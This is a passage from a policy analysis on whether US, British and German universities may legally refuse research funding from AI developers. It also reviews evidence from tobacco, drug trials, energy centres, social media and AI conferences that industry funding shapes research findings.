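In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected the argument that professors have a constitutional right to choose their own research subjects, even against their university's wishes. Virginia had barred state employees from viewing sexually explicit material on state computers unless their agency head approved it for a genuine research project or similar purpose. Six professors at public colleges sued, although none had asked for permission.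 The court wrote in its opinion that any special right of academic freedom "inheres in the University, not in individual professors". Eight of the twelve judges ruled against the professors, and seven of the eight joined that opinion.

Under *Urofsky*, a professor at a Virginia public university could not use constitutional academic freedom to challenge a ban on AI developers' money. The facts of the case also help the university, because Virginia's professors could still view the restricted sexually explicit material on their own computers, much as researchers under a funding ban could study the same subject with money from another source.

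*Urofsky* would be less useful to a university in a dispute with its state. The legislature imposed the restriction, and the court upheld it while declaring that academic freedom belonged to universities. The chief judge, who did not join the main opinion, accepted the law because it left approval within the universities' own governance. A law ordering universities to take an AI developer's money would leave them no such role, but little in the majority's reasoning suggests that a court would intervene.

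According to the AAUP, at least six federal appeals courts have recognised the academic freedom of professors at state institutions, and two of them, the First and Seventh Circuits, have extended it to research. But in *Kilborn v. Amiridis* (2025), Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, writing only for himself, said that when a professor and a university disagree about what counts as effective teaching and scholarship, "the university has to win". The case concerned a professor's language in class and on exams, and the University of Illinois Chicago had never argued that it had academic freedom of its own. Easterbrook wanted courts to consider that argument when a university made it properly.

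A university defending a funding ban could make this argument, but it would have to deal with Frankfurter's condition that a university decides "on academic grounds". A refusal based on the risk of biased research easily fits that description, while one based on moral disapproval of the company fits it less well, for much the same reason that Stanford's committee worried about institutional orthodoxy.

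### Professors as public employees

Another group of cases treats the professor as an employee of the state. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a deputy district attorney claimed that his employer had punished him for writing a memorandum about serious misrepresentations in a police affidavit. The Supreme Court held that public employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for that speech. Because research is one of a professor's official duties, this rule, applied literally, would leave scholarship at state universities with no constitutional protection from the university itself. Justice David Souter pointed this out in dissent, and the majority left open whether the rule covered "speech related to scholarship or teaching".

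In *Demers v. Austin* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that *Garcetti* does not apply to scholarship or teaching. David Demers, a tenured professor at Washington State University, had circulated a pamphlet proposing to separate his school's professional programmes from its more traditional academic side. He said that administrators retaliated with false performance reviews, two audits and a disciplinary notice. The court found that he had written the pamphlet as part of his job, but said that judges must use an older test for such speech, from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). They ask whether the speech addressed a matter of public concern and, if so, whether the employee's interest in speaking outweighs the employer's interest in running the workplace.

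*Demers* gives individual professors a right they can assert against their own university. The University of California Office of the President (2014) advised its campuses that even comments on reorganising a faculty might qualify for protection. In May 2026, according to the law firm LCW, the same court ruled for a University of Washington teacher over a parody, finding that students' distress did not justify suppressing a controversial view. A public university in the western United States would therefore take a considerable legal risk if it punished a professor for praising an AI developer or for criticising the university's ban on that developer's funding.

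The law is less certain elsewhere. Lieberwitz (2026), in *A "Perfect Storm"*, describes the lower courts as mixed on whether *Garcetti* applies to scholarship. Lawyers were still asking the Supreme Court to settle the question in a petition in *Pesta v. Bloomberg* (Kelly, 2026). The uncertainty matters because officials do not have to pay damages for violating a right that was not clearly established when they acted. Demers won on the law, but the administrators were immune from damages for this reason.

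### Whether declining a grant restricts speech

Demers complained that the university had punished him for something he wrote. A professor whose university declines a grant can still write anything, so a court would first have to decide whether the refusal restricts speech.

In the nearest case, two deans at the University of Connecticut Health Center kept a tenured researcher named Radolf out of a proposal for Defense Department money. Radolf claimed that this violated his academic freedom, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut (2005) found that no court had ever recognised a professor's First Amendment right to take part in a particular grant, and Radolf's lawyer conceded this. The cases he cited involved officials who had forbidden a subject or scared people away from it. Radolf had kept his salary and laboratory space, and was doing similar research with colleagues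 at Yale and the University of Rhode Island.

Radolf also argued that the deans had taken his property without a fair procedure. The court disagreed, because participation in a proposal was a benefit that the deans could give or withhold, and the Health Center would receive the money. But it did not decide whether a professor who already leads a funded project could make such a claim. In an earlier New York case, *Hamid v. John Jay College*, a judge had let one go forward. That professor said that leading the grant had raised his income, that tenure gave him a right to unimpeded research, and that his supervisors had removed him because of his earlier work on sensitive topics. A ban is therefore safer if it applies only to new proposals, as UC's proposed tobacco ban did.

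Other judges need not follow this trial court decision, and the deans in the case wanted the Defense Department's money. No US court appears to have ruled on whether a university may refuse research funding because of who is offering it. A judge deciding that question would probably begin by asking, as the Connecticut court did, whether the professor could still do the research.

A professor could answer that taking away payment for speech can restrict it. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995). Congress had barred federal employees from accepting honoraria for speeches and articles. The law didn't prohibit the speech itself, but the Court struck it down for the lower-ranking employees who had sued, because losing the fee would discourage them from speaking. Most of their speeches and articles had nothing to do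 with their jobs, and the Fourth Circuit stressed in *Urofsky* that this was central to the decision.

Sponsored research is part of a professor's job, so the honoraria case is of little help in challenging a ban on grants. It would be more useful against a state university that forbade its faculty to accept speaking fees from AI developers in their own time. The university could reply that a computer scientist's talk on AI is closely related to her work, but it would still have to defend a rule about what she does outside her job. If it refused a grant, it would only have to explain why it did not sign the agreement.

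### When the reason for refusing matters

A public university's motive for refusing a grant can create a First Amendment problem even if the refusal would otherwise be lawful. In the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), UC researchers, rather than the university that administers the awards, sued over federal grants cancelled by the Trump administration. The court left in place the part of an order protecting grants that agencies had ended because of their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion, but lifted the part covering grants ended by form letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026) reported that the court found the first group of cuts probably violated the First Amendment because the government aimed to suppress views it disliked.

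The government took the case to the Supreme Court. In its petition, *Trump v. Thakur*, the Department of Justice asks whether the First Amendment prevents the government from considering the viewpoints that academic research furthers. If the appeals court's approach survives, it should matter to state universities as well as federal agencies. A state university could not safely block AI developers' grants to stop its economists from publishing optimistic papers about AI. Blocking the same grants because a developer had falsified test results would carry less legal risk. The outcome in court might depend on what administrators had written to one another beforehand.

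Judges would look harder at a ban on a developer's money for research on AI's social effects, modelled on UC's tobacco proposal, than at a ban on all the developer's money, because the narrower rule singles out a subject. The narrow ban affects fewer projects and is easier to justify to colleagues, but a public university would need good evidence that it was guarding against conflicts of interest and not objecting to particular conclusions.

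An AI developer might also sue if a state university cancelled an existing agreement because of the developer's lobbying. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment limits the government's power to end a contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech on public issues. The Court said it was not deciding the case of companies seeking their first contract, so turning down a new offer is less risky than cancelling an existing agreement.

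### Whether a refusal is itself a form of speech

Supporters of a ban often want the refusal to send a message, so the First Amendment might seem to protect it, at least when a private university or an individual researcher refuses. The best guide to whether it does is a dispute over boycotts of Israel.

Under Arkansas's Act 710, state bodies may contract with a private company only if it certifies that it is not boycotting Israel and will not do so during the contract. The statute's definition of a boycott includes refusing to deal and ending business activities in order to limit commercial relations with Israel, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A newspaper that did not want to sign sued a trustee of the University of Arkansas. The full Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld the law in *Arkansas Times LP v. Mark Waldrip* (2022), with one judge dissenting. The court reasoned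 that refusals to deal are commercial decisions, which are "invisible to observers unless explained", as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted the main opinion. The newspaper remained free to criticise Israel and Act 710.

By the same reasoning, a researcher who quietly declines Anthropic's credits is making a purchasing decision, and only her explanation of it counts as speech. A state could not punish her for publishing an essay against the company, but it might be able to penalise the refusal itself, at least in the states covered by the Eighth Circuit. The analogy is imperfect. An academic who turns down a grant is also deciding what research to do and for whom, and a court might consider that closer to expression than a newspaper's choice of suppliers.

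### Promises in faculty handbooks

The First Amendment does not restrain private universities, so their professors must rely on other protections. Lieberwitz explains that academic freedom can become legally enforceable when a university includes it in its policies, employment contracts or union agreements. According to the president of the University of Rochester, virtually every leading private university has adopted by contract a version of academic freedom similar to the one courts developed for public universities.

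Courts sometimes enforce contractual guarantees of academic freedom. Marquette University, a private Catholic university in Wisconsin, suspended the political scientist John McAdams over a blog post that criticised a graduate instructor by name. In 2018 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the university had breached his contract's guarantee of academic freedom and ordered it to reinstate him.

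McAdams had a promise about speech, but a professor challenging a funding ban would need one that covers funding. The most widely used text on academic freedom is the 1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure, which hundreds of handbooks incorporate, according to the AAUP's *Academic Freedom of Professors and Institutions*. It entitles teachers to full freedom in research and publication, but adds that research for pecuniary return "should be based upon an understanding with the authorities of the institution". A professor could argue that this phrase refers to personal profit, not to a grant that covers research expenses. The university could argue that it covers any research a company pays for. Under either reading, the statement does not give professors a right to choose their funders.

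Stanford's promise of freedom to seek support from any source is much more favourable to the professor. If a court treated it as part of the employment contract, a ban on funding from an AI developer might breach it. Stanford would probably reply that the policy covers only seeking money and states an ideal without creating an obligation. It could also amend the policy before adopting a ban. Many universities reserve the right to change their handbooks, and courts disagree about when a change binds current employees.

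Public universities also make such promises, and a faculty handbook may protect their professors better than the Constitution does. Writing about disputes over campus speech, Finkin (2025), an emeritus law professor at the University of Illinois, called the First Amendment "a rather weak reed to lean on" and thought that universities' protective policies had also lost much of their strength.

### Campuses with unions

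A union can strengthen a professor's complaint against a funding ban. If its agreement with the university protects academic freedom, the union may be able to take the ban to an arbitrator, who can decide whether it violates the agreement without deciding any constitutional question. The union may also argue that the university had to bargain with it before adopting the ban.

Employers generally have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but not over basic decisions about what the organisation does. A ban on research grants could count as either. California's law on collective bargaining in higher education is unusually specific, since it excludes the content and supervision of research programmes from bargaining at the University of California (UC). UC could argue that this exclusion covers its choice of sponsors. That argument would be harder to make for a ban on private consulting,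 which affects what employees earn outside work. Even when an employer can make a decision without bargaining, it often has to bargain over the effects, such as what happens to technicians whose wages came from a grant.

Few tenured professors at private research universities have a union. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court decided that Yeshiva's faculty had so much authority over academic affairs that they counted as managers, whom federal labour law does not protect. The more power a private faculty has to adopt or block a funding ban by vote, therefore, the less likely it is to have a legal right to bargain over one. Many private universities have unions of doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, whose wages often come from grants.

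### What a state legislature can require

State legislatures have more control over public universities than any faculty body does, and some have already ruled out certain funders. In 2023 Florida barred its public universities from taking grants from, or making agreements with, organisations based in certain "countries of concern", including China, Russia and Iran, unless a state board approves. The restriction extends to companies, so it would cover research money from a Chinese AI developer such as Alibaba or Moonshot, but not from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which are American.

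Other statutes penalise boycotts. By 2019, 27 states had laws similar to Arkansas's Act 710, according to a court filing cited by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Texas adopted the same method in 2021 to discourage boycotts of energy companies. These laws place the duty on companies that want state contracts, so they do not directly forbid a university to refuse a company's money. An AI developer selling subscriptions to an Arkansas public university might have to certify that it does not boycott Israel, but as a supplier, not as a research sponsor. The clearest conflict would arise if a public university refused Google's money because of the company's work for the Israeli government. Even then, the refusal would conflict more clearly with the statute's purpose than with its text.

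No state appears to have passed a law that bars public universities from accepting support from American AI developers, or from refusing it. A legislature could do either, but it would meet more resistance in a few states, including California and Michigan, where the state constitution gives certain universities power over their own affairs. The University of California's Regents could argue that this power includes choosing research sponsors. A university without this status would have to persuade lawmakers, because a public body usually has no First Amendment rights against the state that created it.

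### The United Kingdom

Britain protects academic freedom by statute. In England, the main duties under the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 took effect on 1 August 2025. A university's governing body must take reasonably practicable steps to secure lawful free speech, including the academic freedom of its staff. The Act defines this as their freedom within the law to question received wisdom and to put forward new ideas and controversial or unpopular opinions, without risking their jobs, privileges or chances of promotion. Scotland has separate legislation with a similar definition.

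The definition covers ideas and opinions and does not mention funding. The Act protects people from losing privileges because of what they think or write, and a ban on an AI developer's grants would apply equally to the developer's supporters and critics. A lecturer might still argue that access to the grants is a privilege the university has taken away, but the claim would be stronger if the university made exceptions for researchers whose conclusions it liked.

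Charity law is more likely to make refusing a grant legally difficult. Most English universities are charities, and their trustees must act in the interests of the charity's purposes, so they need a reason connected with those purposes to refuse a donation. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the High Court allowed two charities to avoid investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, even at some financial cost. The judge warned trustees to be careful about deciding on purely moral grounds, because a charity's supporters may legitimately disagree. The case was about investments, but the same caution seems to apply to grants. A university that refused an AI developer's money to protect the integrity of its research would have a stronger legal defence than one that refused because its trustees disapproved of the company.

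### Germany

In Germany, Article 5 of the Basic Law, the national constitution, guarantees freedom of research, and individual professors can invoke this right against their own universities, most of which are public bodies. Section 25 of the federal framework act for universities, the *Hochschulrahmengesetz*, applies the principle to outside funding. The sixteen states now make most university law, and their statutes largely follow the same model.

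Under section 25, university researchers are entitled to carry out projects funded by third parties as part of their official duties. They must notify the university but do not need its approval. The university may deny or restrict the use of its staff, equipment and buildings only as far as necessary to protect its other work and other people's rights and duties, or to deal with later costs. The university normally administers the money, but it should usually let the researcher manage it personally if the researcher asks and the funder's terms allow it. A German university would therefore need a statutory reason to obstruct a grant that an American university could block by declining to sign.

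Dislike of the funder is not among those reasons. If OpenAI offered to pay for a project in Munich that needed no unusual facilities, the university could ask about running costs and the effect on teaching, but it would struggle to justify refusing the money because of OpenAI's conduct. The professor's right has limits. She must still perform her other duties and cannot use the grant to take over a laboratory that colleagues need, and the right does not oblige any company to offer money on acceptable terms.

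Some German universities have nevertheless tried to rule out military research through *Zivilklauseln*, or civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986, when its academic senate rejected research with military aims and called on its members to decline topics and funds that could serve armament. That wording asks individual researchers to decline but does not expressly forbid them to accept. Other universities' clauses range from general statements of purpose to procedures in which an ethics committee reviews doubtful projects.

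Lawyers disagree about whether a civil clause can bind a professor who objects. The Basic Law contains no general exception to the freedom of research, so any restriction must protect something else of constitutional rank. Supporters of the clauses cite the constitution's commitment to peace and universities' right to govern themselves. Opponents answer that the constitution also provides for armed forces, so research for national defence cannot violate it. Bremen's university law requires the state's institutions to have civil clauses, while Bavaria prohibited them in 2024.

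A clause against AI developers would be harder to defend than one against military research, because the constitution contains a commitment to peace but nothing comparable about AI companies. Civil clauses also mainly restrict the purpose of research, whereas a ban on a developer would stop a professor from using its money even to study rare diseases. A German faculty that objected to a company would be legally safer passing a resolution like Bremen's, which urges its members to refuse.

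The table sets out who may decide in each system, assuming that no special statute applies to the funder.

| Who decides | US public university | US private university | German public university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing board | May refuse a funder for everyone, within the limits of the First Amendment, state law and its own contracts | May refuse a funder for everyone, unless a handbook, employment contract or union agreement prevents it | May set general research policy, but a binding ban on a funder would probably violate researchers' rights |
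| Administration | May decline to sign an award or accept a gift, if the board's rules allow it | The same, if the university's own policies allow it | May not require approval; may restrict staff and facilities only on statutory grounds |
| Department or other unit | Has only the powers the university gives it; at UC it may not refuse a colleague's award because of the source | Has only the powers the university gives it | May manage shared resources, but has no general power to forbid a colleague's project |
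| Individual researcher | May decline; may not accept a sponsored award for the university alone; may consult within employment rules | The same | May decline; may carry out an externally funded project after notifying the university |

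## Whether funding changes what researchers find

A university that turns down an AI developer's grant to avoid biased research is on firmer legal ground than one that simply disapproves of the company, but it still needs reason to believe that the money would bias the research. There is a great deal of evidence, mostly from medicine, that company-funded studies tend to produce results that favor the company. There is much less evidence about why, and very little of it concerns AI.

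A company can get research it likes by changing what researchers do, or by funding researchers who already agree with it and leaving them alone. The published papers may look the same in either case, but rules that protect professors from pressure don't stop a company from choosing whom it funds.

### How money can affect a study

If an AI developer pays a laboratory to find out whether its chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, the money could affect which questions the laboratory asks, how it runs the tests, whether it publishes the results and how it describes them.

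As O'Connor and Callender warned, companies can influence which questions researchers study by paying for accurate research on something else. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction". Tobacco companies, for example, promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. The chatbot's developer might similarly pay for studies of how patients phrase their questions, which could be useful but would not examine the model itself.

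Researchers also have a lot of freedom in their choice of method. Scientists commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's own researchers used a looser 10 per cent cutoff in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Collaborative studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election were stricter because they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. In one of them, people who left the platform seemed less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The figure for that result was 1.5 per cent before the correction and 7.6 per cent after it, so the researchers did not count it as significant, though it would have met the 10 per cent cutoff. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the contrast alone doesn't show that anyone chose a rule to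 please Meta. But it does show that an ordinary technical decision can determine whether a result counts as significant.

A company that controls the results can hold back the ones it dislikes. In the late 1970s, ExxonMobil accurately predicted global warming and did not disclose what it knew. More recently, four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on the risks its apps and virtual-reality headsets pose to children. Meta said that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. A university can bar sponsors from vetoing publication, but this will not stop a researcher from quietly dropping a test that went badly for the sponsor.

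Even a laboratory that publishes all its results can interpret them favourably. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2 per cent of conversations, one researcher may call it largely safe, while another may multiply that figure by the number of patients who use it and call it a public health problem.

A company that does none of these things can still fund scientists whose methods and opinions already suit it. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. The scientists are sincere and their work may be sound, but they now have more money, publish more and win more promotions than colleagues who see things differently.

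### Tobacco companies' internal documents

The clearest evidence of influence comes from tobacco, because historians can read what the companies wrote to one another. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) uses internal documents and court testimony to show that the company ghost-wrote two reports published by the International Advertising Association in 1983 and 1986, which listed a marketing professor, J. J. Boddewyn, as editor. The reports concluded that advertising bans had not significantly reduced smoking, and opponents of advertising restrictions cited them for years. The Tobacco Institute, which represented the major American manufacturers, then helped arrange for Boddewyn to present the findings to Congress.

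Selection can't explain that case, because the company supplied the text. But two reports are too few to show how common ghost-writing was, and Davis called for a search for other examples.

The company influenced the 16 Cities Study of secondhand smoke through the choice of method. Barnes and colleagues could detect this because they had archival evidence of the company's control and could reanalyse the data, a combination outsiders rarely have. Nobody who studies AI developers' funding has a comparable archive.

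Other researchers have compared many publications instead of investigating one. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero asked why review articles on passive smoking reached different conclusions. Reviewers summarise other people's studies, so they cannot blame an unusual conclusion on their own data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. This kind of comparison is good at detecting favourable interpretation and bias in which studies a reviewer includes. It cannot show whether the money changed the reviewers' minds or the companies had hired people who were already sceptical.

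### Drug trials and sweetened drinks

Medicine has the most evidence, partly because most reports of clinical trials name their funders. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 of these studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials. Its results were similar to those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes one of these, a Cochrane review of 48 papers, in which company-sponsored studies were more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked and to conclude that it was beneficial.

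Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, analysed 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92 per cent) and in 85 of the 106 where industry shared the cost with others (80 per cent). Favourable results were therefore about 15 per cent more common when industry was the only funder, a risk ratio of about 1.15.

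Siena and colleagues instead reported an odds ratio, of 2.9. The odds are the number of favourable results divided by the number of unfavourable ones. They were 279 to 24, or nearly 12 to 1, for trials funded by industry alone, and 85 to 21, or about 4 to 1, for the others. The odds ratio is the first of these divided by the second. When most results are favourable in both groups, the odds ratio is much larger than the risk ratio, so a reader who takes 2.9 to mean "three times as likely" will greatly overestimate the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.5 to 5.4.

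All of these trials had some industry funding, so the comparison leaves out independent research. The difference could also have innocent explanations. A company may pay the whole cost of a trial when it is confident that the drug works, and doctors may cite successful trials more often, which would make those trials more likely to enter the sample. The figures don't show whether the difference comes from selection or from any of the four mechanisms.

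*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compares review articles on artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. The risk ratio is 17.25, with a wide confidence interval (2.34 to 127.29) because there were only four sponsored reviews. If one more of them had been unfavourable, the ratio would have been 11.5. Excluding reviews that did not disclose their funding lowers the original ratio to 7.5.

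The same comparison found that sponsored reviews were no more likely than the others to have serious methodological faults. Three of the four sponsored reviews had a high overall risk of bias, as did 20 of the 23 others. A university using an ordinary quality check would therefore not have picked out the sponsored reviews, even though their results were so different.

The medical evidence applies best when a developer pays for tests of its own model, since this resembles a drug company funding a trial. The opportunities for bias may be even greater in AI, because drug researchers commonly have to register a plan in advance, while people who evaluate AI models can often choose their own test questions and scoring rules. But drug companies run many trials themselves, and a professor with an unconditional grant is more independent than a company's employees.

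### Gas money and university energy centres

Energy research provides an example closer to the university disputes. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (2022), Almond, Du and Papp studied the reports of 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They used public donor information to identify the centres that depended heavily on fossil fuel companies, including those at Columbia, Stanford and MIT. They then scored more than a million sentences as positive or negative using VADER, a program that relies on a list of rated words.

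Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable sources such as wind and hydropower. They were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, a trade group. Centres that depended less on the industry wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas. The funded centres' reports and tweets were also more positive when they named a company that funded the centre, although a tweet thanking a donor for attending a conference would naturally be positive.

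Jason Bordoff, who directs Columbia's centre, and Geoffrey Heal, also at Columbia, dispute the study in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). They show that VADER scores the mood of the whole sentence, whatever the sentence implies about gas. It gave a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They also found that about a third of the 1,556 "sentences" from Columbia's reports were fragments such as table headings and page numbers, and that VADER had rated almost 80 per cent of these fragments as positive. When they asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in the same passages, it classed 24 per cent as positive, compared with VADER's 68 per cent.

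This is a serious criticism of the measurements, but it does not fully rebut the comparison between centres. If VADER mis-scores every centre's sentences in the same way, its errors are more likely to hide a difference between centres than to create one. Bordoff and Heal's February 2025 response gives new scores only for Columbia's sentences about gas. To show that the difference was not real, they would also have needed to rescore the other centres' sentences about gas and every centre's sentences about renewables.

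Their objection to the comparison groups is more damaging. Columbia's centre studies geopolitics and energy markets, while many of the others concentrate on climate and sustainability. A report on Russia's gas exports will describe gas differently from a report on methane leaks, whoever pays for it. In *Comments on Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) add that the less dependent centres were more favourable towards oil. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that funding shapes findings, because most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas. They also say that those centres wrote more positively about gas than about wind.

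However, funding may affect which subjects a centre studies. A centre might study gas markets partly because donors will pay for it. Comparing only centres with the same interests would be fairer, but it would miss any influence the money had on the choice of question.

Almond and colleagues' study is best read as showing a correlation between funding and tone. Bordoff and Heal note that Almond and colleagues acknowledge having no causal evidence. Bordoff has an obvious interest in defending the centre, which is a reason to check the criticisms but not to dismiss them. Bordoff and Heal (2025) announced a longer version of their argument that September in *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*. Few other studies could help settle the matter. For their 2024 review, Hiltner and colleagues went through thousands of articles on industry funding and found only a handful about oil and gas companies,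 according to Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy*.

### Social media research

Research on social media is a closer parallel to AI research. Google and Meta operate in both fields, and social media researchers rely on the companies for data much as AI researchers rely on them for models.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, searching public records for links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. An author had a tie if one of these companies had employed or funded them, or if they had collaborated with its staff, within the period for which the journal requires disclosure. At least one author had such a tie in 49 per cent of the papers, but a link was visible to readers in only 20 per cent. Of the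 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties. Cailin O'Connor, a co-author of the study, later helped to organise the philosophers' open letter on disclosure.

The true share may be higher. For journal editors, the team could compare public records with CVs, and only 14 per cent of the years of company funding they found appeared in the public records. But the definition of a tie is also broad. Collaboration was the most common tie, so a sociologist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft scientist would count even if Microsoft had never paid her. The 49 per cent figure is therefore a better measure of contact with the companies than of dependence on their money.

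Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had ties to companies, but authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always did. About a third of the editors also had ties, and none of the published papers disclosed them. Researchers who refuse company money may therefore still have their work judged by people who accepted it.

To look for an effect on which questions researchers study, the team sorted the papers into five subjects. If there were no effect, about half the papers in each subject should have had ties. Ties were more common than that in research on how people share misinformation, and much less common in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which would make sense if companies preferred to support research that places responsibility on users. But the share with ties was about as expected in the other three subjects, including mental health, where bad news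 could be very damaging to Meta.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported people who already had them. They also did not test whether, within a single subject, papers with company ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. The study is strong evidence of poor disclosure and moderate evidence of a link between company ties and research topics, but it is not evidence that the findings were wrong.

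### Ties between AI researchers and companies

Concern about AI funding is older than the current developers' programmes. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argued that large technology companies were using strategies familiar from the tobacco industry, funding academic work to look responsible, influence research questions and find receptive academics. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of the computer science professors in their data had at some point received money or an award from such a company or had worked for one, though the job could have ended years before. These data measured how common the ties were, and the claim that they distort research rested largely on the comparison with tobacco.

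Later studies are much larger but still mostly count ties to companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and checked whether their acknowledged funders included companies. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10 per cent of the papers, while public bodies and nonprofits funded 51 per cent. The share with company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. The data end in 2022, before most of today's grant and credit programmes began. They also omit NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences, because the database did not cover it.

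*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) reports a much higher figure because it counts something else. Bosten and Kleinberg checked author affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots, and found at least one company employee on 27.65 per cent of them. In 2024 the share was more than one in three. They treat every such paper as having a conflict of interest. Their measure therefore counts a paper that openly lists a Google employee as an author, but not one by a professor with an undisclosed consulting contract. At the time, the field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts.

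Neither count measures how the ties affect the findings. Gnewuch and Ruas did find that about 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than papers with other kinds of funding did. This may be because companies support talented people and give them better equipment, or because company-funded researchers work on the same fashionable problems. If their work were biased, though, its popularity would spread the bias further.

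Research on AI safety has had a little more scrutiny. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers from companies with papers from universities and finds that the companies' influence is greatest in research on aligning and testing models before release. This emphasis suits developers, which have to make a model work before selling it, but it might leave harms that appear after release for others to study. The comparison covers research by companies' own staff, so it cannot show whether a professor who accepts a company grant changes research topics as a result.

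Interviews in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also suggest that experts in AI safety and ethics distrust company research. One interviewee, a policy manager at a nonprofit, said that companies have a business incentive to make their models look extremely robust. Another thought that people in AI safety were themselves prejudiced against traditional academic research. These interviews show what experts believe about bias but do not measure it.

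*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that an article on science-based AI regulation did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice president of Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, whose businesses future regulation might affect. The omission is little evidence of whether the article's recommendations were good, but policymakers who read it could not take those interests into account. No comparable study appears to have examined company funding in the economics of AI, a field in which Anthropic now plans to spend $200 million.

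Some authors already disclose far more than journals usually require. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist covering research grants, free computing or model access, past jobs at AI companies, shares in them and relatives who work for them. In it, the researchers report that they received nothing from AI companies and that a Swiss public grant paid for about $70 of model use. If most papers included this information, researchers could compare results from people who pay for a model with results from people who use it free.

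Such a comparison would still not separate influence from selection. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest studying researchers' work before and after they join a company, and the same approach could be used for grants. Better still, a developer with more qualified applicants than it has credits for could choose among them at random. If the recipients then published more favorable assessments of its models than the rejected applicants did, the support would be the likely cause.

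The table shows how far each kind of evidence goes.

| Study | What it can detect | Does it separate influence from selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, on tobacco advertising reports | Favourable interpretation written by the company | Yes, through internal documents |
| Barnes and colleagues, on the 16 Cities Study | Choice of method | Yes, through evidence of company control |
| Barnes and Bero, on passive smoking reviews | Favourable interpretation and choice of studies | No |
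| Siena and colleagues, on drug trials | More favourable results, from any of the four mechanisms | No |
| Almond and colleagues, on energy centres | Differences in tone, from interpretation or choice of question | No |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues, on social media | Choice of question | No |
| Gnewuch and Ruas, on AI conferences | None of the four; it measures funding and citations | No |
| Bosten and Kleinberg, on language processing | None of the four; it measures company affiliations | No |

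### What the university committees could have found

Stanford's and Columbia's committees found no proof that oil money had compromised research on their campuses. Defenders of individual choice can fairly cite this, but neither committee did the kind of study that might have found such proof.

Brest and colleagues reviewed the published research and met Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who studies industry disinformation. They accepted that, according to this literature, policy research with fossil fuel funding is favourable to fossil fuels. They did not compare the conclusions of Stanford researchers with and without such funding. Instead they relied on researchers' integrity, peer review and disclosure. They added that if corporate, government or nonprofit money biased research towards the funder, almost all university research would be tainted. But funders differ in how much they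 stand to gain from a particular result.

Columbia University's committee declined to judge the dispute between Almond and Bordoff, but wrote that Almond's study illustrates the risk of bias, and of the appearance of bias, that comes with significant fossil fuel funding. It also asked the university's advisory group on research risk to keep following the literature so that Columbia could revisit the issue.

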